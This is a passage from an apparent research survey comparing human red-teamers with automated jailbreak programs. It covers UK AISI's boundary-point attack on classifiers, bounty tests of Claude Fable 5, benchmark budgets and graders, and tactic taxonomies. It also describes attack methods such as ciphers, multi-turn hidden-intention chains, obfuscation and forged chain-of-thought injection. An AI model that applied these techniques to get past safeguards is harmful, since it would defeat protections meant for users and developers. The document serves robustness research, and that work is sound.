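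The search sets off the classifier many times before it finds something that works. It sent more than twice as many queries as there were chats in the whole public demonstration. UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned. It therefore recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each exchange separately. Anthropic and OpenAI have added measures against this attack. UK AISI has not released its code or the attack texts, and left some details out of the paper.

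*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* was later accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference abstract keeps the claim that the attack is, "to the best of our knowledge", the first fully automated one to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. It also keeps the point that the attack triggers many flags. It drops the preprint's claim that the attack was the first automated one to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from human attacks. The preprint's abstract said that such defenses had survived thousands of hours of human red-teaming, while the new one refers to both expert and automated red-teaming. The abstract gives no reason for these changes, and dropping a claim to be first doesn't mean the result was wrong.

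### How long experts need

UK AISI also measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the second. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

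The factor of 40 comes from only two systems, which the report doesn't name. The red-teamers used an already public attack on the first, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it. For the second, they had to develop a new attack. Differences between developers may also explain part of the gap. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, said that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. He called expert time a rough metric and said his team was working on better ones.

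Protection also varies within a single model. Davies described one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute attributes this to how much work a company puts into defending each subject. It found that more capable models were hardly any harder to attack. In data from a Gray Swan contest, scores on GPQA, a science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models.

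Two later results concern requests for help with cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that the jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the other result, from tests shortly before Fable 5's release in June 2026.

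| System | Requests | Expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two unnamed systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, already public |
| Second, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, newly developed |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cyberattacks | A few hours | Answers to single-message requests |
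| Claude Fable 5, continued | Cyberattacks | About two more days | Some steps of longer agent tasks, but not whole tasks reliably |

Fable 5's safeguards appear to have withstood attack the longest, but UK AISI says the time its team took is neither a measure of relative robustness nor directly comparable with its tests of other safeguards. The Fable 5 results were interim, and the team had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks during a short testing window.

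### Tests of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 is for the public, and when its classifiers detect a risky request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said robustness testing was essential to confirming that Fable 5 was safe enough for general release, so the results became part of its safety case.

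Anthropic prepared a series of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a software vulnerability or writing ransomware. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that if testers failed, the likely reason would be the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability. Several groups then tried to get the tasks done.

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task; none universal |
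| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one strategy; about five more on Boundary Point Jailbreaking | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; none universal |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated agent | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

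The automated agent, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 with its default safeguards and 57% against Opus 4.8, so the drop to 5% is large. Anthropic doesn't think the remaining 5% shows a serious weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses. The two jailbreaks from the public bounty were also on simpler tasks of this kind.

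The agent could go back to an earlier point in the conversation or start again when a classifier blocked it. Bounty participants couldn't go back after a block, and they had no programming access to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks. Anthropic mentions both restrictions as reasons for caution, and adds that its verification requirements and the short duration of the private bounty limited the number of attempts on Fable 5.

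Another outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none. UK AISI's red-teamers got answers to requests of this type within a few hours. A test with only known attacks would therefore have missed this weakness.

Trajectory Labs' failure to find a universal jailbreak with Boundary Point Jailbreaking is weak evidence that the method no longer works. Defenses that Anthropic had already added against it may explain the failure, but the testers also had only about five days, and a company researcher had earlier needed several weeks just to reproduce the attack. The testers did get some single-message answers and made limited progress on agent tasks.

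### A bypass three days after release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and a second Anthropic model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and it called the reported bypass narrow.

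According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Access returned on July 1. Anthropic also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

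Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the safeguards were for. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it treats a jailbreak as minor if it only gets such requests through. It is developing a severity scale from 0 to 4 with other companies. A draft it published in July adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the severity is 0.

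Under this scale, the same output can be rated serious one year and harmless a few years later. In one of the draft's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. The severity is higher in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, and zero today, when every scanner detects it. A count of severe jailbreaks can therefore fall over time even if the safeguards stay the same.

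When a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general public information, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so people can easily mistake one model's answer for the other's.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says that it improved GPT-5.6's safeguards against universal jailbreaks that "intensive automated red-teaming" had found. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, it concentrated on the model's own refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

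These figures can't be compared with the 5% for Fable 5. OpenAI counted refused requests, while Anthropic counted completed tasks, which can take hundreds of turns. OpenAI's post presents its figures as evidence of better model training, and its service also has classifiers and account monitoring. VentureBeat noticed a similar mismatch in earlier system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported success rates over 200 attempts by a trained attacker, while OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks of GPT-5.

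According to the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer worked, ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers, and used internal and external jailbreak testing. OpenAI concludes that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long interactions.

### Unequal effort, selective disclosure and patches

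None of these tests gave people and programs the same budget against the same target. An hour of a bounty participant's time is not equivalent to an hour of a UK AISI expert's, and neither can be converted into queries. A fair comparison would fix the version of the safeguards, give both sides the same feedback and the same freedom to start over, and limit both by cost or by the number of blocked requests. The choice of limit matters because the institute's program succeeded at a low dollar cost but set off far more alarms than a careful person would.

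Companies and their testing partners also decide what to publish. UK AISI doesn't name the two systems in its 40-fold comparison. It withholds attack details for good reasons, but without them outsiders can't check whether an attack still works. Failed automated attacks may go unreported, and so may weaknesses that human testers found and a company fixed before release. Davies said that jailbreaking is hard to track from the outside, because posts on social media make it look very easy and some company papers make it look very hard.

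The targets also change, because testers report what they find and the company fixes it. The released system is often not the one they broke. Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version of the safeguards, then needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. OpenAI describes its work with the institute on biological safeguards as continuous and not tied to any one launch. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but a later attacker who fails may have faced a better defense, so the failure is little evidence that the attacker was weaker.

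## Experiments that vary one condition at a time

Most comparisons of human and automated attacks change several conditions at once, such as conversation length, the number of attackers and the feedback they get. A gap between the two could therefore reflect a real human strength or only the different conditions.

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one condition and holding the rest fixed. They have mostly done this with programs because, unlike a person, a program will repeat an attack 120 times under identical conditions. The results still matter for comparisons with human attackers because they show how much a success rate can change when the type of attacker stays the same.

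### Three attackers on one defense

Li and colleagues measured the rates for untuned algorithms and for people against RR, a version of circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues measured the rate for a tuned program against circuit breakers.

| | Six untuned algorithms | Scale AI's red-teamers | Reinforcement-learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench behaviors broken | 8.3%, pooled | 51.7%, pooled | 100% |
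| Adapted to the defense | No | Yes, during the attack | Yes, through training |
| Could see | Replies; two of the six also saw the weights | Replies | Replies and word probabilities |
| Effort per behavior | Default settings | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | 32 sessions of five tries |

The widest gap is between two kinds of automated attack, with human red-teamers in between, so whether the attacker was human can't be what mattered most. Knowing how the defense worked probably mattered more. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker model the methods section of the paper that introduced circuit breakers. They scored its attempts partly by the probability the defended model assigned to the words of a harmful answer, so they could measure progress even while the model still refused.

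Adaptation may not have caused the whole difference in the table, because the tuned attacker also had more information and more tries than most of the others. The two studies may also have used different underlying models or different sets of behaviors.

Schwinn and Geisler's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and Thompson and Sklar's *Breaking Circuit Breakers* had already reported attacks on circuit breakers in 2024. Li and colleagues cite both as gradient-based attacks. They also list Schwinn and Geisler's among the attacks that edit a model's internal values, a type they left out of their own tests because a chatbot's users can't make such edits.

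*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test of adaptation. It gave an attacker model 120 tries at each harmful behavior. In one condition the model's weights stayed fixed, and in the other they were updated after every group of tries, based on how well those tries had worked. Both conditions started from the same weights, which were reset before each new behavior. The table averages the results for three attackers.

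| Target | One try | 120 tries, fixed attacker | 120 tries, learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.7% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

Learning during the attack raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%, and it helped in all 12 combinations of attacker and target, by 9 to 23 percentage points. Going from one try to 120 raised the average much more, by about 47 points. These targets had only their ordinary safety training. Learning might matter more against an added defense, where an attack that doesn't adapt can fail every time.

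People routinely adapt their attacks. One of Scale's red-teamers had relied on a particular tactic against CYGNET, found that it hardly ever worked on LAT, and switched to another. Untuned algorithms can't do this, which accounts for part of the human lead in 2024. The remaining human advantage is that people adjust without anyone having to write a scoring function or run training.

### Repetition and pooling

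The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K, which Chouldechova and colleagues used for repeated tries, also applies to crowds. If 500 people work independently and each has a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. With 29 such scenarios, the crowd would break all of them 83% of the time. The contest's pooled rate of 100% on 29 scenarios is therefore compatible with each person having only a 1% chance of breaking any given scenario.

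By the same arithmetic, repeated runs can help the program, which broke 69% of the scenarios in a single run. If each run had an independent 69% chance of breaking each scenario, five runs would together break 1 − 0.31^5, or 99.7%, of them. But the program may fail on the same hard scenarios every time. The table shows three invented cases, each with a 69% success rate for a single run.

| Chance of success per run | One run | Five runs pooled |
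|---|---|---|
| 69% on all 29 scenarios | 69% | 99.7% |
| 100% on 17 scenarios, 25% on the other 12 | 69% | 90% |
| 100% on 20 scenarios, 0% on the other nine | 69% | 69% |

In general, if the program's chance on scenario i is p_i and there are M scenarios, the expected pooled rate after K runs is

(1/M) · Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^K]

This rate is never higher than the one calculated from the average p, and the gap widens as p varies more across scenarios. Extra runs make no difference on scenarios that the program always breaks or never breaks.

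Hu and colleagues' results show that the effect can be large. One of their attackers, which writes attacks without using feedback, succeeded on 7.5% of behaviors against Llama-3-8B with one try and 49.0% with 120. If every behavior had been equally hard, 120 tries would have broken practically all of them. Against gpt-oss-20b, the attacker's success rate rose from 1.0% to 27.5%, but equal difficulty would have raised it to 70%.

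This kind of repeated sampling is called Best-of-N, after a 2024 method that resends a request with random changes. Hu and colleagues use it as the baseline for more sophisticated attacks with the same budget. With 120 tries each, PAIR and TAP, two well-known methods that refine attacks based on the target's replies, averaged about 14% and 15%, compared with 55.9% for plain repetition.

Differences between people raise the pooled success rate, whereas differences between scenarios lower it. Two attackers who each have a 50% chance on a scenario will together break it 75% of the time. If one always succeeds and the other never does, their average is still 50%, but together they always break it. Open contests tend to attract people of very uneven skill, so pooling favors them over a group of similar people with the same average.

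A company that releases a model faces all its attackers at once, so the success rate pooled across people may be the right measure of its risk. But a comparison that pools people should also pool runs of the program, up to a similar total cost. Nasr and colleagues' results don't show where between 69% and 99.7% the pooled success rate of five runs would fall, though the large differences they saw between runs suggest that some failed attacks would have succeeded in another run.

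### Does conversation matter?

Most successful human jailbreaks in Scale's study used more than one turn, including 85.7% of those on the unlearned model. But the red-teamers chose to work this way, and they might have succeeded with one message. Li and colleagues suggested a future experiment that restricts people to a single turn, which would test more directly whether the extra turns help.

Studies that use automated attackers often report a large benefit from conversation. In *AutoAdv* (2025), the attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. The paper attributes this to gradual steering and to the attacker's use of earlier replies. However, an attacker with five turns also gets five chances to elicit a harmful answer. If one message succeeds 35% of the time, at least one of five independent messages would succeed 88% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent,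 so this doesn't prove that the conversation was useless, but the extra chances alone could produce a gap that large.

The scoring rule also matters. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules for automated conversations. One counts only the target's final answer, and the other counts a success if any answer in the first ten turns is harmful. Under the second rule, a fair comparison should give a single-message attack as many tries as the conversation has turns. Scale's test partly used this more generous rule. For a human red-teamer's conversation to count as a success, GPT-4o had to judge at least one reply harmful, and human reviewers also had to approve the jailbreak.

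*MultiBreak* (2026) gives the best evidence that conversation helps attackers. With one attempt each, conversations succeeded more often than single messages on the same harmful requests, and longer conversations did better. But the single messages came from a different attack program, so attacker quality varied too. The paper also groups the requests by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, which may favor conversations of that length.

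*David vs. Goliath* (2026) found a much smaller difference. The researchers trained one AI agent by reinforcement learning to jailbreak another, once with up to three turns and once with a single turn and a larger text budget. On the hardest tasks, the best success rates during training were 77.4% with up to three turns and 73.1% with one. The single-turn attacker settled on messages of about 70 tokens and didn't use its extra budget. The experiment changed little besides the number of turns, but it tested only short conversations, and extra turns may help attackers more in long ones.

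These results are consistent with each other if conversation is mainly a convenient way to build a context in which the model will comply. An untrained attacker can discover that context step by step, while a trained one may learn to supply it in one message. Ha and colleagues' condensed conversations, which often worked as well as the originals, also fit this explanation.

Format still has some effect. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that prompts with identical content can have different outcomes depending on their structure. Better protection against single-turn jailbreaks didn't guarantee protection against multi-turn ones, or vice versa. A test that uses only one format can therefore miss weaknesses, whether a person or a program runs it. Programs can now hold conversations too, so the difference in the number of turns was more a flaw in the 2024 comparison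 of human and automated attacks than a human advantage.

### Equal budgets and stricter graders

*MT-JailBench* compares five multi-turn attack programs on the same 159 harmful behaviors, changing the budget and the grader separately. The programs' original settings allowed up to 50 messages with the target. The equal budget gave every program at most ten, with up to three retries per turn and no restarts. The researchers either used each program's own grader or required three graders to agree that an answer was harmful. The table shows the success rates against GPT-4o.

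| Attack | Original budget, own grader | Equal budget, own grader | Original budget, three graders | Equal budget, three graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo went from fourth place to first. The two conditions also hurt different programs. ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes when the budget shrank, and FITD lost four-fifths when the graders had to agree. Crescendo did slightly better with a smaller budget, probably because of chance variation between runs, so differences of about five points in this table may mean little.

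The ranking also depends on the target. Under the strictest conditions, X-Teaming beat Crescendo on GPT-5, by 25.2% to 18.3%. If the ranking of five programs can change like this, then a claim that people beat "automated attacks" depends heavily on which program, budget and grader the comparison used.

### What graders accept

Requiring several graders to agree reduces false alarms, but the graders may all make the same mistake. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, point out that most graders check whether an answer looks like what the attacker asked for, and few check whether it is correct. For example, plausible instructions for a hacking attack may be useless if one step is wrong.

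They tested this with 154 answers in which models had responded to harmful requests with deliberate errors instead of refusing. Five existing types of grader accepted between 57.1% and 95.5% of these answers as successful jailbreaks. The researchers' own grader, which breaks an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources and checks whether the order makes sense, still accepted 42.2%. They did not verify that every answer was wrong, so some acceptances may be correct.

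In another test, the researchers rearranged the steps of 137 how-to articles so that at least one step came before something it depended on. Three graders changed their verdict on only 1.5% to 16.9% of the articles they had accepted in the original order. The other two changed theirs on 71.9% and 81.7%, but also on 26.6% and 13.3% when the new order was valid. The researchers' own grader did better on this test, changing its verdict on 61.0% of the broken orders and 9.6% of the valid ones.

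Wu and colleagues then regraded samples of answers that earlier benchmarks had labeled as successful jailbreaks. On three of four benchmarks, their grader rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers. Errors on this scale could reverse a comparison. For example, if a program succeeded on 60% of requests and people on 50%, but 51% of the program's successes and 22% of the people's were invalid, the corrected rates would be about 29% and 39%.

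Whether a test should require correct answers depends on its purpose. Wu and colleagues present their standard as an addition to existing ones, because a model that gives incorrect instructions for a crime has still failed to refuse. The problem mainly concerns jailbreaks, since in many prompt-injection tests software checks only whether the agent took an action, such as sending an email or changing a file.

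Human review doesn't automatically solve the problem. Scale's reviewers checked whether answers met HarmBench's criteria, not whether the instructions would work, and the red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity.

Scale's figures for the algorithms may also be inconsistent. Li and colleagues write that reviewers removed GPT-4o's false alarms, but the published rates for the six algorithms convert to 30 successes on RR, 30 on LAT and 404 on DERTA. These add up to 464, the same as the number of responses that GPT-4o had flagged. Either this number already excludes the responses that reviewers rejected, or the published rates include them. If the rates include them, the algorithms did worse than reported and the human lead was larger.

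A grader causes a different problem when a program uses it to decide when to stop. Feng and colleagues note that a language model may judge the same answer differently on a second reading, even with its randomness turned down. An attack that stops at the first acceptance will therefore count some mistaken acceptances as successes. If a grader wrongly accepts 5% of harmless answers at random, a ten-turn attack has about a 40% chance of recording a false success. The remedy is to have a different grader score the final answer.

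### Feedback, incentives and skill

In *MT-JailBench*, the two strongest attack programs under controlled conditions, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after reading the target's previous reply. The other three plan their messages in advance. Replacing Crescendo's way of writing messages with another program's substantially reduced its success, while changing the rules for revising or retrying had moderate effects. A combination of Crescendo's way of writing messages and X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying beat both programs on 19 of 21 target models.

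In Hu and colleagues' tests, PAIR and TAP did worse than repeated sampling despite using the target's replies. Hu and colleagues argue that a fixed model can learn only so much from a growing record of failed attempts. People seem to learn more from the same information, though few experiments so far have given people and automated attacks identical feedback.

Incentives can change a success rate even when the attacker's ability stays the same. A contest entrant who breaks a scenario on her tenth attempt has a success rate of 10%. If the shortest attack wins a prize and she submits 40 shorter versions, of which two work, her rate falls to 6% even though she now has a better attack. A program's scoring function can also reward the wrong thing, as in the test of StruQ.

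Programs vary in skill, as people do. Against GPT-4.1 mini, Hu and colleagues' three attackers broke 49.0%, 75.5% and 86.0% of behaviors with the same 120 tries and no learning. These differences are as large as many of the reported gaps between people and programs. A comparison of one group of people with one program is therefore weak evidence about people and programs in general, unless both are among the best available.

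The time people need is an imperfect measure of skill or difficulty. Scale's red-teamers averaged 13.9 minutes per successful attack on RR and 17.3 minutes on LAT, even though they broke far more behaviors on LAT. These averages leave out the behaviors on which people ran out of time.

### Why defenses fail on new attacks

Changing the attacker has such large effects because most defenses protect against a limited range of attacks. When developers train a model on known attacks x_1 to x_n, they adjust its weights θ to reduce its average error on them:

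minimize over θ: (1/n) · Σ L(θ, x_i)

The loss L is high when the model does what the attacker wants. An attacker isn't interested in the average and looks for any single input x, among all the inputs the system accepts, for which L is high. A low average over a few thousand examples sets no limit on the worst case. The alternative is to search for the worst case during training:

minimize over θ: max over x in A of L(θ, x)

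Here A is the set of attacks that the search can reach. OpenAI did a rough version of this when it trained GPT-5.6 with an attacker model. The protection is still reliable only against attacks in A, which may be why GPT-5.6 did much worse on attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training.

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3 70B trained on known attacks, using injections built from templates in a setting without software tools. Nasr and colleagues attacked it as an agent with tools. The benchmark's static attack succeeded in 35% of scenarios on the original model and 5% on MetaSecAlign. The search program succeeded in 100% of scenarios on the original model and 96% on MetaSecAlign, but the median number of queries before its first success rose from 14 to 37.

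Nasr and colleagues add that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A defense built using a benchmark's attacks, or similar ones, will score well on that benchmark. In ordinary machine learning, a system that does well only on familiar cases is still useful for those cases, but an attacker will deliberately choose unfamiliar ones.

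Training on short conversations has a similar limit. Li and colleagues point out that developers often use single-turn examples to teach models to refuse. In a long conversation, the model has already given several helpful replies, and the harmful request may depend on those replies but look harmless by itself. This may partly explain why gradual conversations got past RR in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests.

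Filters can also miss attacks unlike those they were trained on. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested were small classifiers trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. People and adaptive programs both found attacks unlike the known ones, while a fixed list of old attacks mostly contains kinds the developers had anticipated.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

To find out whether people or programs are better at attacking a defended model, a study would have to match these conditions, or at least report where they differ.

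| Condition | How a difference can mislead | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A newer version or an extra filter may stop one side's attacks | Freeze the model, its settings and all its protections |
| Tasks | One side may get easier requests or choose its own | Assign the same requests or scenarios to both |
| Number of tries | More tries raise the success rate without better attacks | Give both sides equal budgets and show results as the budget grows |
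| Pooling | A crowd's combined result may face a single run | Pool both sides or neither, and also report individual results |
| Conversation | More turns may only mean more chances | Allow both sides the same number of turns and test single messages separately |
| Feedback | Scores or probabilities may reveal progress that replies hide | Show both sides the same information |
| Knowledge of the defense | An informed attacker can skip much of the search | Give both sides the same description |
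| Preparation | Training or practice on similar targets may decide the result | Report the time and computation spent beforehand |
| Incentives | Prizes or scores may reward something other than new successes | Reward the same outcome and separate first successes from later tries |
| Skill | Beginners or weak programs may stand for their whole group | Recruit experts, use the strongest programs and report the spread |
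| Grading | Errors may favor one side | Use the same independent grader and have experts check a sample from each side |
| Cost | An hour of work and a thousand queries have no common unit | Compare at equal cost, and also at an equal number of blocked requests |

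## Which weaknesses humans find and which algorithms find

Even a fair comparison of success rates wouldn't show how many different weaknesses each side found. Suppose a program gets a model to produce 90 of 100 harmful behaviors with variations of one trick, and a person gets it to produce 30 with ten different tricks. The program has the higher success rate, but the person has shown the developer ten problems to fix. Once the developer blocks the program's one trick, the program may fail on every behavior.

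A success rate doesn't measure how many distinct weaknesses an attacker found, whether those weaknesses were already known, or which kinds of harm they made possible. To judge any of this, researchers have to read and sort the attacks, and few studies of human and automated attackers have done so in detail.

### The tactics of Scale AI's red-teamers

The best description of how human red-teamers attack models comes from the 2024 study of four defended models. Scale AI's red-teamers sorted their successful jailbreaks into seven tactics, a list the company had developed over dozens of commercial projects.

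| Tactic | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks for the harmful content outright |
| Echoing | Asks the model to repeat, confirm or expand a harmful statement |
| Hidden intention streamline | Sends a series of messages that seem harmless one by one but add up to a harmful request |
| Injection | Supplies a specific input to get a particular output |
| Obfuscation | Buries the harmful content in harmless symbols, questions, synonyms or data |
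| Output format | Asks for a specific style or format |
| Request framing | Gives the request a context, such as fiction or an emergency |

Each jailbreak got one label, for its dominant tactic, even if it combined several. Direct requests, obfuscation and hidden intentions worked on all four defenses, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the defenses share vulnerabilities. However, the labels cover only successful attacks, so they can't show whether a tactic is common because it works well or because people try it often.

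The seven tactic categories are also broad. The study's example of obfuscation is a trick the red-teamers called Opposite Day, combined with look-alike characters. In the survey, red-teamers described Opposite Day as very effective on DERTA and useful on CYGNET, but said LAT was almost immune to it. Obfuscation still worked on LAT, so they must have found other ways to obscure their requests. Defenses that are vulnerable to the same tactic can therefore have different weaknesses that need different fixes.

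The survey suggests that red-teamers looked for whatever was peculiar to each defense. Against RR, which produced gibberish after certain words, they looked for ways to avoid those words. Against LAT, one person got good results by asking for a particular tone. The rules of the test may also have affected which tactics they used. One red-teamer said the team could no longer use a tactic that had worked well on DERTA, presumably because of the rules.

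### Ciphers and what they cost the attacker

A more recent collection of human attacks is quite different. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Most came from experienced red-teamers, either through the company's bounty program or from the British and American government institutes that test AI models. The rest came from academic papers. Nineteen use ciphers to encode the question and the answer, and the other nine use methods such as role-play, injected instructions and optimized strings of text.

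The two-thirds share of ciphers can't be generalized to everything people find, because the researchers chose the jailbreaks to cover a broad range of realistic techniques, and many came from attacks on safeguards against biological weapons. Those safeguards include classifiers that read the conversation, so attackers have a strong reason to make it unreadable. Scale's red-teamers faced no separate filters. The difference between the two collections is probably due more to the defenses than to the people.

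Zhu and colleagues also measured how much worse a model performs while jailbroken, which success rates don't measure. They ran five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology, on several Claude models. The smallest, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, partly because it couldn't decode the harder ciphers. Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%.

On the three models that Anthropic protects with Constitutional Classifiers, complex ciphers got past the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated attack, got past it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. A single run of the automated attack also produced 135 different attack texts, but they all work the same way, so a developer would reasonably treat them as one weakness.

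### Are the algorithms' attacks new?

Programs have mostly found kinds of attack that people already knew. The search program that Nasr and colleagues ran against eight of their 12 defenses tried encodings, foreign languages, unusual formats such as computer code and poems, and disguises such as fake system logs. The researchers write that "at a glance" they saw no completely new strategy.

A glance could miss something, but the result is plausible because the program's attacks were written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was presumably trained on a lot of text about known attacks. The program's successful attacks look much alike, even though it saved its best attempts of each type to keep the attacks varied. The paper prints 16 of them, one for each of two models under each of seven defenses and with no defense. Nearly all present the malicious action as a routine administrative step. Most of the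 examples probably come from the same scenario, which may partly explain the similarity.

OpenAI says that early in training, its attacker GPT-Red tried crude commands to ignore previous instructions. It later learned to write a "fake chain-of-thought", text that imitates the private reasoning a model produces before it answers. When the target reads this text in a search result, it may treat it as its own reasoning and act on the conclusion.

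Wallace and colleagues call the discovery "independently novel" in a footnote that also credits a concurrent paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). That paper describes almost the same attack, called CoT Forgery, and appeared in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's paper. Only OpenAI has the training records that could confirm its claim that GPT-Red was first.

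GPT-Red learned the attack because the attack earned rewards, whereas Ye and colleagues designed theirs to test a theory about why prompt injection works. A model receives everything as one stream of text, with markers that show which parts come from the user, a tool or its own reasoning. The researchers suspected that models infer where a passage comes from by its style and largely ignore the markers.

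Researchers tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of the requests when these were sent alone or with standard jailbreaks. When the requests included forged reasoning, the models complied with about 60% on average. Absurd reasons for complying worked nearly as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the models don't seem to have examined the argument. When the researchers rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

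People invented CoT Forgery, but a language model writes each attack, without revising it or having access to the target's weights. In an ordinary comparison, it would count as an automated attack. A success rate mostly measures how well a method produces examples of a class of attack, rather than its ability to find a new class.

How new fake chain-of-thought attacks are depends on how finely one divides attacks. People had already imitated system messages and a model's earlier replies, and the search program's disguises included fake completions. Imitating private reasoning applies the same idea to text that only recent models produce. The discovery was still useful. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of GPT-Red's fake chain-of-thought attacks in one test, and GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

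### Rewarding an attacker for variety

Attack programs trained by reinforcement learning tend to repeat themselves, because once they find an attack that works, repeating it brings the most reward. A language model that is simply asked to write attacks produces varied ones, but they rarely work.

At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get both. First, a language model produced thousands of specific goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. Then the researchers trained an attacker on these goals. It attacked several times in a row for each goal and could see its earlier attempts. Its reward was a product of four terms:

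R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length

R_example favors a first attempt that stays close to a sample attack for that goal, which keeps attacks on different goals apart. R_length discourages padding, because the attacker could otherwise seem original by adding random text. R_diversity applies from the second attempt on:

R_diversity = 1 − max over t of sim(s(p_t), s(p_T))

Here p_T is the new attack and p_t is any earlier one in the series. The function s turns an attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then removes the part that reflects the goal, leaving mainly style and tactics. The function sim measures how similar two attacks are. The attacker therefore gets little reward for an attack that resembles even one of its earlier attempts. Because the terms are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another.

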